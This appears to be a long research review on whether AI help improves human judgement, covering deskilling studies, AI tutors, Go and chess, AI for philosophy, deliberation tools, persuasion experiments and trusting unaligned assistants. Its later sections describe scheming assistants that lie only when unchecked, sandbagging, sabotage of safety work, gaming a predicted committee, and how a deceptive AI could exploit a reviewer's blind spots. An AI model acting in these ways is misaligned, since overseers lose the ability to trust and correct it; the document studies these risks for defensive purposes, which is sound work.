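The less experienced doctors found more with the AI. Most of the gain they seemed to keep afterwards disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last stage. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage, but the interval for their performance after the AI was removed is wide, from roughly 23% to 31%, so the trial does not rule out a fall almost as large as the Polish one. The trial also had no group that never used AI. By the last stage, the less experienced doctors had on average about 17 months more practice than in the first, which could have hidden a loss.

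The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade after people stop using AI. Budzyń and colleagues think the Polish doctors may have become less focused and felt less responsible when working without it. A lapse in attention would be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge, but it could be just as dangerous when a reviewer's AI assistant fails.

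*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials and found that doctors in training detected more adenomas when they used AI. This does not show that they become better at working alone, which the review names as the priority for future research. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who had learned with AI later carried out better examinations, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

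### Tutors that withhold the answer

An AI's effect on learning can depend on whether it gives students the answers. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a tutor version that used hints written by teachers and avoided giving the answer, or with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. In an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the tutor scored about the same as those who had practised without AI.

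The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so this study is better evidence for hints than the fractions experiment is. The tutor prevented most of the harm, but its large benefit during practice did not carry over to the exam.

In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 physics students at Harvard one topic through an AI tutor at home and another in a class built around group exercises. The students typically learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in slightly less time. The tutor's designers had given it worked solutions and told it to take students through them one step at a time. The students took the test straight after each lesson, so the trial did not measure how long they remembered the material.

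Over longer periods, some evidence suggests harm. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework did worse on a later test of what they remembered. The evidence on calculators is more hopeful. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They add that a calculator leaves the student to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can do all the reasoning.

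### Go and chess after superhuman programs

Professional Go players provide the best evidence that people can learn from an AI over several years and keep what they learn. They study with programs far stronger than any human, then compete without them. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used a modern Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's preferred move. Players began to make significantly better moves after 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. They also played more moves that no one had tried before in the same position, and these new moves were better than earlier novel moves.

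Memorisation explains part of the improvement. Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that players improved most in the early part of the game, where they can learn sequences by heart. But Shin and colleagues' results suggest that the programs also encouraged players to question traditional strategies. Neither study can rule out other causes, because no comparable group of professionals went without the programs. Still, players had improved little for decades and began improving soon after the programs appeared, which is strong evidence that the programs were responsible.

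Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract lessons directly from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They kept only the patterns that were characteristic of its games but not of human games, and that a weaker program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied the moves AlphaZero would have made, and attempted new positions of the same kinds. All four did better on the new positions.

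The study had four participants and no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from practice with unusual positions. It shows a possible way to teach experts something an AI has learned and people have not, without first putting it into words. The method also depended on AlphaZero's moves being good, which anyone can confirm by playing out the games. A safety reviewer who learned from an assistant this way would also learn its mistakes, unless there were an independent check.

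Wu and colleagues describe another chess study, in which Poulidis and colleagues found that the effect of AI help depended on whether the AI told players what to do or only where to focus. An assistant for safety reviewers could show them where to focus by marking the section of a safety case that most needs checking and leaving the reviewer to decide whether it is sound.

### Practice for overseers

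Experience in aviation suggests which skills an overseer might lose first. According to Margondai and colleagues, automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of a situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. A reviewer needs similar skills when an assistant goes wrong.

The experiments support using assistants that make people attempt the problem first and then offer a hint or an explanation. A reviewer who writes down an estimate of the danger before reading an AI's argument would also get this kind of practice. But attempting the problem first may make people less accurate while they are using the AI, since the people in Ming's small forecasting study who used an AI to check their own guesses did badly. A company might therefore use one version of an assistant for training and another for urgent decisions.

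Regular work without AI may not be enough to maintain skill. The Polish doctors did almost half their examinations unassisted after the AI arrived, and their detection rate still fell. One difference between the doctors and Go players is feedback. A player who makes a bad move often loses the game, whereas a doctor who misses a growth may not find out for years, if ever. Safety reviewers are in much the same position as the doctors, so they would probably need practice cases with known answers, prompt correction and occasional tests without AI.

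No trial has tested whether people who supervise AI systems keep the gain when the AI is removed. Most of the randomised experiments lasted between a few minutes and a few hours, and the studies that lasted months or years lacked a comparison group that never used AI. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling.

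A large company has the resources to run a longer trial. The trial would need about 830 unassisted decisions from people who had used the AI, and another 830 from people who had not, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 77% to 71%, the gap in the corrected fractions experiment. Twenty reviewers in each group could provide these by judging 42 test cases each, though they would need somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to be similar. Finding 42 realistic safety cases with known correct verdicts would be harder than finding the reviewers.

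## Whether AI help extends to values, strategy and philosophy

The experiments on debate, assistants and retained skill mostly used questions with known answers. Advocates of augmentation hope that AI will also improve judgement about goals and long-range strategy, where people may learn the right answer too late for it to help, or never learn it.

### Fast and slow feedback

The main objection to this hope, which Dai has made for several years, is that AI improves fastest where someone can quickly tell whether it is right. Training needs either a great deal of data or feedback that is quick and easy to get, and philosophy and long-range strategy offer little of either. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a technique behind much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the reasoning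 that led to correct answers more likely. Developers can repeat this millions of times with equations, but the results of a twenty-year strategy take twenty years to arrive, and a moral theory may never produce a result that anyone could check.

Philosophy lacks feedback almost by definition, because questions that people find a reliable way to settle usually move into a separate field, as the questions of physics did. Dai therefore wants researchers to work on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how to tell when it has succeeded. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he reports making little progress alone and asks why virtually nobody else is interested.

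Dai describes a philosophical problem as a tree of arguments, objections and replies that grows exponentially. If every argument drew three replies, the tenth round alone would contain about 59,000 replies. Philosophers who have read the same part of the tree often reach different conclusions, and choosing which branch to explore next takes judgement. AI could extend the tree much faster than people can, but it might explore the wrong branches or write more than anyone has time to read. People would then be tempted to let AI draw the conclusions, especially if new technology kept raising urgent ethical questions.

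In Dai's worst case, AI slows philosophy down in absolute terms. AI could become better at inventing plausible arguments, and at convincing people that their own bad ideas are good, than at making real progress. Forethought shares this concern and warns that people misled by their tools might hand the universe to digital minds that are not conscious, or mistreat digital minds that deserve moral consideration.

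The problem also affects alignment research. Dai expects AI to help with the parts of alignment that people can easily verify, which would leave the philosophically confusing parts as the bottleneck. For example, an argument that a new system is safe may depend on what counts as manipulating someone, which no test suite can settle.

Some of Dai's critics say he defines the problem too broadly. They argue that if a good future required solving philosophy in general, nobody could make progress, and the impossible standard would become a reason for policies with large downsides, such as a pause. They prefer to work on narrower questions, such as how people with different values can strike bargains. Dai's defenders reply that narrowing the problem too early brings back the assumptions that metaphilosophy is meant to examine. They ask only that some researchers work on metaphilosophy, which seems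 reasonable even if Dai is probably wrong.

### Replies to the feedback argument

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, notes that people have some philosophical knowledge even though evolution never rewarded them for it. People know, for instance, that stars still exist after passing beyond the visible universe, although nobody can check. Evolution selected for reproduction, and a general ability to reason came with it. Developers who deliberately train AI to reason well might do better. Adelstein thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions.

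Adelstein also expects philosophy to advance quickly because it needs no experiments. Dai concedes that AI might speed up philosophy and strategy more than science, since scientists have to wait for results. But without experiments, it is also harder to find out that an answer is wrong. The two writers disagree mainly about whether careful reasoning can correct itself without outside evidence. Adelstein acknowledges that reflection might only make an AI's beliefs consistent, which would not help if they were wrong to begin with.

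One of his proposals is an escalating ladder. Philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions, and developers use the grades to train better systems. Those systems then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, as many readers of a great philosopher can. The plan also has to work at every step. If each generation had a 95% chance of steering the next one correctly, the chance of ten successes in a row would be only about 60% (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). In a Forethought interview with Adelstein, Fin Moorhouse doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as the plan needs.

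Under another proposal, from Carl Shulman, developers would train several AI systems to reason in different ways, which Adelstein calls epistemic constitutions. One system might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple theories. Developers would then trust the systems that did best at mathematics, science and forecasting on questions whose answers nobody can check. This would filter out methods that work badly everywhere. But two systems could forecast equally well and still disagree about ethics, and their forecasting scores would be no reason to prefer either. Adelstein accepts that moral questions may depend on having the right starting intuitions.

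Adelstein suggests trusting conclusions that different AI systems agree on. But systems trained on the same human writing could agree because they share its mistakes, just as panels of similar AI judges add few independent votes. Agreement would be better evidence if the systems had learned from different material or predicted the same surprising facts by different methods.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, replies differently in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to be able to do philosophy by default. A superintelligence would know how people would extend their ideas to new cases, but it would be harder to make it reason that way when it acts. There may also be no objectively correct way to extend a moral idea to a new case, so people may need AI to follow specifically human methods.

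Carlsmith agrees with Dai that ethics is unusually hard to evaluate. Researchers who cannot yet test a forecast about 2040 can still grade older or shorter-range forecasts, and can try out safety arguments on systems that pose little danger. Ethics has no such substitute, because a moral view can become popular without being right. But Carlsmith doesn't think people must solve these problems now. They need AI systems that behave safely and help with the next few steps, and an AI needs little sophisticated philosophy to refuse to kill people or escape human control.

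Carlsmith's plan leaves most philosophy until later, but it still requires AI to get at least one difficult concept, manipulation, roughly right early, because people will soon work with AI systems that could manipulate them. These systems will have to judge what counts as manipulation in situations that their users cannot fully understand. Suppose an assistant can predict that one true fact will frighten a safety reviewer into rejecting a case and that another will reassure them. It has to choose which to mention first, and the reviewer may never learn that the order affected the verdict.

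### Evidence from 2026

The pattern Dai describes is clear when mathematics is compared with ethics, but less so in the fields between them.

| Field | How people learn whether an answer is right | Results reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A computer can check a formal proof | AI systems solved famous open problems |
| Forecasting | The event happens or it doesn't, often within months | The best AI systems were statistically tied with professional forecasters |
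| Judging new businesses | The venture succeeds or fails | Adding the best human's predictions to the best model's made them no more accurate |
| Moral argument | No agreed test exists | Training with an AI judge made a model more decisive without improving its judgement |

Forecasting and business are a partial answer to Dai. Both require combining messy evidence, and feedback arrives much more slowly than in mathematics. AI now does well at both, so slow feedback is evidently not an insurmountable barrier. But people in both fields do eventually find out whether they were right, and a forecast for the next few months tests only part of what a strategist needs. A strategist also has to decide which questions to ask and which outcomes would count as success.

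The moral-argument study is the most directly relevant to Adelstein's ladder. The AI judge's preferences followed rhetoric most closely, which suggests that a grader meant to assess reasoning can reward style instead. This was one study of one training method, so a better judge might avoid the problem.

Nobody has measured AI's progress in philosophy well enough to settle the matter, and the two assessments that follow are personal impressions. Adelstein thinks current models reason better than most undergraduates and worse than doctoral students. A sceptical commenter on Forethought's essay said that AI still could not reliably tell a reader whether a paper in an unfamiliar field was sound, and had noticed no improvement.

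Training on checkable answers (RLVR) might make models worse at open questions. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* points out that RLVR usually gives a model no credit for saying it doesn't know, so a guess scores at least as well. In one test of older OpenAI models, o3 made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. RLVR may also narrow the range of ideas a model produces. Some models solve more problems before RLVR than after it when they get many attempts at each one, though researchers disagree about how general this is.

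The same essay notes that RLVR also helps models follow a long argument and check its steps, which philosophers need to do too. It proposes comparing saved versions of a model from different stages of training. The test could include questions with false premises, such as why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent (he did not), and contested questions worded as if they were settled. Trained philosophers could grade whether the model noticed the problem with each question and considered alternatives. This would test part of Dai's argument with few resources, and the essay's author knew of nobody who had tried it.

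If the problem is a shortage of data, solving it could make AI more dangerous. A commenter on Goldhaber's *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* asked whether AI could learn to reason well from scarce data without becoming more capable at everything else. Goldhaber replied that developers could pay experts to produce examples of good reasoning about vague questions, or build systems that get better reasoning out of existing models. These approaches would be safer than a general advance in learning, but they also depend on human judgement, because someone has to decide which examples are good.

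### Agreement in groups

AI could also help people reason about values together, without having to supply the answers. The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small British group each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings to simulate an election and choose a winner. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

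The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views often moved closer together after the process. The successful statements reflected the majority's position but also accommodated dissenting views, so the system did more than repeat what most people already thought.

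Later work took similar methods outside the laboratory. *Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders* (Konya et al., 2025) reports on a process involving about 138 people between April and July 2024. It produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of participants on each side supported. Reaching such agreement during a war is a considerable achievement, though all the participants were already working for peace.

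Neither study shows that anyone's judgement improved. The Habermas Machine chose statements that it predicted group members would endorse, so it optimised for approval, as training on human ratings does. It did not check facts, so a group that shared a false belief could have received a clear, fair and popular statement of that belief.

Where researchers have been able to compare agreement with accuracy, more agreement has not reliably meant more accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, for instance, AI judges answering factual questions became less accurate when they had to reach a consensus. On a question of values, though, agreement has some worth of its own, because people have to live with the decision and may reasonably prefer one that most of them accept. Their agreement is better evidence that the decision is legitimate than that it is wise.

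Dai doubts that better-organised deliberation would be enough. People disagree about which arguments are good as well as about conclusions, so they may not share a standard for deciding which arguments should win. He also thinks people often adopt moral views to gain status and rarely admit it, because admitting it would lower their status. A private AI mediator might reduce that pressure by letting people change their minds without an audience. The Habermas Machine collected opinions in writing, but the study was not designed to test whether privacy has this effect.

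A better experiment would look for signs of good judgement other than agreement. Researchers could test whether participants still endorsed the decision a year later, whether they could state the opposing case accurately, and whether separate groups given the same evidence in a different order reached similar conclusions. These tests couldn't prove that a group had chosen well, but failing all three would be a good reason to distrust its choice.

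### Persuasion and accuracy

The ability that lets AI help people reconsider their views also lets it mislead them. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the largest experiments on persuasion. They covered 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 people in Britain, each of whom talked to one of 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Models persuaded people mainly by presenting a lot of information.

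The researchers checked more than 466,000 claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This does not prove that false claims persuade better than true ones, because a model pushed to produce many facts may run out of reliable ones and start adding unreliable ones. For the same reason, a case that cites hundreds of tests could be more convincing to a safety reviewer and less accurate.

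Lin and colleagues found a similar reliance on facts and evidence in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), which covered elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Conversations with an AI shifted people's attitudes towards candidates. In all three countries, the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones, although the researchers had told all of them to be truthful.

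Talking with an AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why, then had GPT-4 Turbo respond to those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 99.2% true and none false. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and would resist evidence.

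Correcting false beliefs would be especially valuable if AI were much better at convincing people of true things than of false ones, as Finnveden hoped. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) tested this by having GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about them. Without its safeguards, GPT-4o increased belief about as much as it reduced it. The standard version had very similar effects, and people rated the AI that promoted conspiracies more favourably.

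Two other results were more encouraging. A later conversation reversed the false beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to spread them. Truth can have an advantage when the persuader must stick to facts, but the developer or user has to impose that rule, and it works only where the AI can tell what is accurate. In an argument about how to weigh the interests of future generations, a persuader can avoid every factual error and still lead people to a conclusion they would later regret. The experiments support using AI to correct factual mistakes, but they provide little evidence about whether it would improve judgement about ends.

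Companies and governments could also give people different persuasive AIs. Dai wonders what philosophical answers the chatbot Grok gives its owner, Elon Musk. If powerful people each consulted an AI that had learned to please them, their views could grow further apart even though the help seemed thoughtful to each of them.

### Asking a committee or predicting it

If human judgement about values is this easily swayed, developers must decide how much to rely on it. Sophie Bridgers, who worked on the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, debated this with a critic in an online discussion of the research. She argued that people are by definition the source of information about human values. An AI might describe those values better than a random group of people could, she said, but an action does not fit human values if nobody would endorse it even after careful thought under good conditions.

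Bridgers would therefore improve the conditions under which people give their views. Developers could draw on experts from different cultures, reward careful reflection, and use AI to point out biases and the consequences of what people say they want. To write a constitution for an AI, selected and trained people would first discuss a series of questions. The AI would turn their answers into a draft and show how it would apply in different situations. People would criticise the draft, and the AI could challenge any criticism that contradicted their earlier statements.

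The critic agreed that people are the source but thought making them more accurate was the wrong main plan. People are inconsistent even in neutral settings, and their conclusions depend on what they happen to have read and how someone framed the argument. Some people also regard snap judgements as an important part of being human, so removing them may lose something valuable. The critic would instead have AI learn an account of human values that tolerates inconsistency and disagreement.

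The persuasion experiments support the critic's description of people. If a short conversation can move someone's view in either direction, the view they reach by deliberating will depend partly on who designs the deliberation. An AI that challenges inconsistent criticisms would have the same influence, since it could choose which inconsistencies to mention.

The critic's alternative has the same difficulty. Suppose a person approves of a medical policy described as saving 200 of 600 patients and rejects the same policy described as letting 400 die. An AI that tolerates the inconsistency still has to act. It could average the two answers, give more weight to the one the person gave more calmly, or ask which one they stand by. These rules can lead to different decisions, and choosing between them is itself a judgement about values. Carlsmith's point about human-like philosophy applies here,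 because people may care which rule the AI uses even if none is objectively correct. Asking them which rule it should use leads back to something like Bridgers's committee.

The critic also argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a capable enough AI could predict the committee's verdict. If the prediction is accurate, the AI can treat it as feedback, and the members don't need to meet. Bridgers asked how anyone would know the prediction was accurate.

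Checking the predictions would take many real meetings. If the committee's verdict matched the prediction in all of 299 randomly chosen cases, people could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, because 0.99^299 ≈ 0.05. A committee that considered one case a week would need nearly six years. The result would apply only to similar cases, but the AI would most need guidance on proposals unlike any the committee had seen.

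Even a 1% error rate could be too high if the AI searched for proposals that would pass. If the predicted committee approved one in a hundred of the proposals the real committee would reject, an AI that considered a thousand such proposals would find about ten that passed. If it preferred those ten for other reasons, it would propose them, which is judge hacking with a predicted judge. Accuracy on randomly chosen cases is weak evidence of how well a prediction withstands such a search.

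A perfect prediction would avoid these errors and give the AI the same information as a meeting. It would also reproduce the committee's mistakes, including its weakness for persuasive presentations. Predicting the committee's response would therefore protect against manipulation only if the prediction left out the persuasion. The critic suggested that a predicted committee would be harder to manipulate than a real one because the AI would have no access to actual people, but an AI that predicts the response to a misleading proposal will predict that the committee would be misled. For that protection, developers would have to ask how the committee would respond with full information and plenty of time, and no real meeting could confirm the answer.

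Unlike a prediction, a real committee can also refuse to continue, demand evidence that the AI did not offer, or withdraw its consent when its members' values change. Bridgers expects changes in values to require some human involvement for as long as people use these systems, and she warns that an AI could behave well during checks and differently afterwards. She also accepts that people could give much less input if evaluation shows the predictions to be accurate.

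Their positions are therefore closer in practice than in principle. A company could let an AI act on predicted verdicts in routine cases, send a random sample of them to a real committee without telling the AI which ones, and always convene the committee for irreversible decisions.

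## Whether AI help can be trusted before AI is aligned

Most plans to quickly improve human judgement depend on AI tools, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that the AI in those tools is aligned. The circularity objection is that if people need AI to make them wise enough to align AI, the system that helps them is unaligned, and they may not be wise enough to notice when it misleads them. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, quotes a version by Leahy and colleagues, who see an "ordering error" in such plans because people must achieve alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively to work on it.

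People who accept the objection conclude that humans must do the hard part of alignment themselves. Some think ordinary researchers could do this, while Yudkowsky and Soares want to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith disagrees with both groups. AI systems are already used to check other models' written reasoning for signs of cheating, and he thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up such help because of the objections raised so far.

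The objection is not decisive, because help can be useful without complete trust. An auditor can learn a lot from a dishonest manager's accounts if the auditor can compare them with the bank's records. How much people can safely learn from an unaligned assistant depends on what is wrong with it and which of its statements they can check.

### Honest error, flattery and deception

Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares people to a child who owns a very valuable company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child cannot check references and has to rely on an interview or a work trial. Some applicants are "saints", who want to help. Others are "sycophants", who try to please the child even when this causes harm later, or "schemers", who have their own aims.

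An honest assistant can still make mistakes, such as misreading a test record. Because it isn't trying to hide them, a safety reviewer can estimate how often it is wrong by checking a random sample of its work. This only works if the reviewer can recognise a mistake on inspection, and training on human approval may already have removed the kinds of mistake that people notice.

A flattering assistant errs towards whatever the reviewer seems to want. Carlsmith gives the example of researchers who ask an AI for a plan to build AGI and get one that caters to the flaws in their ideas. A second assistant with the same training would probably flatter them too, so asking it to check the first is a poor test. A better test is to give two copies of the assistant the same safety case, tell one that the reviewer favours release and the other that the reviewer opposes it, and compare their assessments.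 Developers can also reward the assistant for correct answers to questions they can settle independently.

These remedies are not enough against deliberate deception. A scheming assistant could answer honestly whenever it expected a check and lie only in a case that mattered. It could also do poor work on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Carlsmith thinks undetected sabotage would generally do more damage than other undetected faults, because a schemer aims its sabotage at safety efforts.

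Developers may be able to expose a schemer by rerunning it in altered circumstances. Davidson (2022), in *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?*, imagines an AI programmer that gives an innocent reason for writing code in a way that may create a security hole. Developers restore a copy of the AI from just before it wrote the code, and change the surrounding program so that the same code would no longer create the hole. If the copy now writes something different, the stated reason was probably false. Developers can also leave the hole possible and remove the innocent reason. If the copy still writes the same code, the AI was probably lying. An AI could escape extensive testing of this kind only by behaving consistently, which would stop it from waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave.

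A contribution to *Anti-slop interventions* argues that the type of failure may not matter in the end. Whether an AI gives a convincing wrong answer, admits that it doesn't know or sabotages the work, alignment remains unsolved and people may build superintelligence anyway. This is a fair warning about the outcome, but people choosing safeguards still need to distinguish between these failures, because an AI that admits ignorance at least gives them a reason to stop.

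### Helpers too weak to be dangerous

Developers can limit the danger by using helpers less capable than the system they want to judge. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to greatly improve safety work but not to get past people's safeguards and take power. Better safeguards would widen this range. The range may also differ between tasks, since AI might become useful for coordination between rivals before it becomes useful for alignment research.

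Using a weak AI as a helper protects people mainly from deception, because a weak AI that schemes has few ways to turn a successful lie into power. But a weak helper probably makes more honest mistakes than a strong one, and it may miss what the stronger system hides. In the experiments with AI judges, criticism seemed to help only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a helper can easily be too weak to be useful.

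Carlsmith accepts that the sweet spot may not exist, because AI might become able to take power before it can help much with safety. Even if it does exist, developers might pass through it too quickly, or people might fail to get good work out of capable models.

### Practising on questions with known answers

Davidson proposes studying how AI misleads people on questions with known answers, then applying the lessons to questions whose answers are unknown. For safety reviewers, the method would work as follows.

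1. Developers collect claims about past safety cases and establish which are true. In a secure environment, they train a persuader AI to convince reviewers of both the true claims and the false ones, by manipulation if that works.
2. An analyser AI studies the conversations and describes the persuader's techniques in terms people can understand. One technique might be to use the word "important" in slightly different senses at two points in an argument.
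3. Developers train simpler detector AIs to recognise each technique, and people check a random sample of the detectors' work.
4. The persuader tries again on reviewers who now have the detectors' help. The cycle repeats until it stops finding new techniques.

Developers would release the detectors but never the persuader. The detectors would recognise techniques that other systems in use had never been trained to apply. Developers would repeat the exercise for each new generation of AI, to keep people's defences ahead of AI persuasion.

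The method answers part of the circularity objection by reducing how much people must trust any one system. The powerful analyser stays in the secure environment, and the detectors can be too limited to plan far ahead. The analyser might still deliberately leave out a technique. To guard against this, Davidson would reward it for finding a wide variety of techniques and would compare its list with suggestions from people and other AIs.

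Detectors could also report how strongly a technique suggests lying. Suppose that, in similar conversations, deceptive AIs used a certain form of argument three times as often as truthful ones. A reviewer who had thought there was a 10% chance of deception should then raise it to

(0.1 × 3) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9) = 25%.

That is a good reason to examine the argument in a safety case more closely, but it isn't enough to reject the case. Davidson expects the training to encourage honest methods too. Once detectors recognise forms of argument that work much better for truths than for falsehoods, a persuader with a true claim benefits from using them.

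Davidson doubts that the method would work for superintelligence, but thinks it might let people supervise AI trained with 100 times as much effective computing power as they could otherwise manage. Some misleading techniques may appear only in particular settings, and others may be impossible to describe in terms people understand. A detector that examines what an AI says may miss what it leaves out, such as when it undermines a group by omitting anything favourable about it. The method is harder still to apply to philosophy, where some misleading tactics may be specific to the field and there are few agreed answers to practise on.

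A reader of the published version, *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, objected that the research would give people powerful ways to manipulate each other. Criminals and politicians could use the techniques before everyone else learned to resist them, and it may be impossible to teach resistance without revealing the techniques. Davidson also lists leaks as a risk. The objection is strongest for techniques that work on almost everyone, and reviewers most need to know about those.

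### Conversation as an interactive proof

People can use an untrusted AI more safely if it gives them evidence they can check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a series of such checks justifies accepting a claim.

In an interactive proof, a concept from complexity theory, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover with unlimited computing power. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The person asks for details and checks them, rejecting the claim if any check fails and accepting it once enough checks have passed.

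The guarantee depends on two limits. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person performs the check correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does perform it correctly. In the worst case, a check that the person gets wrong always passes. The chance that a false claim survives one round is then at most

1 − c(1 − q).

Suppose a safety reviewer's checks pass at most 20% of false claims when performed correctly, and the reviewer performs them correctly at least 87.5% of the time. Then a false claim has at most a 1 − 0.875 × 0.8 = 30% chance of passing. If it has to pass five independent rounds, that limit falls to 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

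| Checks the claim must pass | Highest chance that a false claim passes them all | Guaranteed chance that a true claim passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 9% | 76.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 0.81% | 58.6% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 51.3% |

The figures in the middle column do not depend on the AI being honest. If the limits hold, a deceptive AI can get a true claim rejected, but it cannot raise the chance of accepting a false one above the figure shown. This directly answers the circularity objection for claims that people can check in this way.

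The last column shows that even if the AI always supplies adequate answers, five rounds guarantee only a 51% chance of accepting a true claim, because the reviewer might make a mistake in any of them. Suppose the reviewer instead used an easier, cruder check that they performed correctly 98% of the time, and that passed about 28.6% of false claims when performed correctly. The limit on the chance of accepting a false claim would still be 30% per round, but the guarantee for true claims would rise to about 90%.

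Multiplying the limits is straightforward when the rounds are independent. Zhang and colleagues do not require independence, but they do require the limit to hold in every round, whatever happened in earlier ones. An average of 30% isn't enough. Suppose a fifth of false claims contain a flaw that the reviewer can never see, and the rest pass each check 12.5% of the time. The average is still

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 12.5% = 30%,

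but about 20% of false claims now survive all five rounds. A deceptive AI that knew about the blind spot could use it every time.

Real reviews could easily go wrong in this way. A reviewer who misunderstands a term in the first round will probably still misunderstand it in the fifth, and all five checks may rely on the same faulty record. The AI could also steer the questions or present accurate answers in a form that is hard to check. Checking with several AI systems may not help much, because they may share the same mistakes.

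Zhang and colleagues' safeguard is to choose checks at random from a complete list that the person wrote before the conversation began. In their example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements against the original records. The guarantee is sound but can require many checks. If the list has 100 requirements, one of them is broken, and the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly, the schedule could still pass 20 checks 83% of the time. Reducing that chance below 5% would take more than 330 checks.

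A safety reviewer has a harder problem, because nobody can write a complete list of the ways a new model might be dangerous. The theory also covers only claims that are definitely true or false, which excludes disputed judgements about values. Nobody has yet measured how reliably people would perform the checks.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, without the prescribed checks or the formal rule for accepting a claim. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct initial answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On a harder set, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Questioning alone is therefore a poor safeguard when the questioner doesn't know enough to choose and perform useful checks.

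### Delegating alignment research

Carlsmith prefers a plan in which AI systems do most of the alignment research. The plan doesn't depend on making people wiser, and people would gradually stop being the main judges of the work. The immediate goal is a system that safely performs every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. He lists such systems as one possible stage on the way to safe superintelligence, alongside a global pause and enhanced human researchers.

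He expects this goal to be easier than aligning a superintelligence, because the system only has to match top researchers. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build the automated researcher. They might be able to build it even if they could not align a superintelligence themselves.

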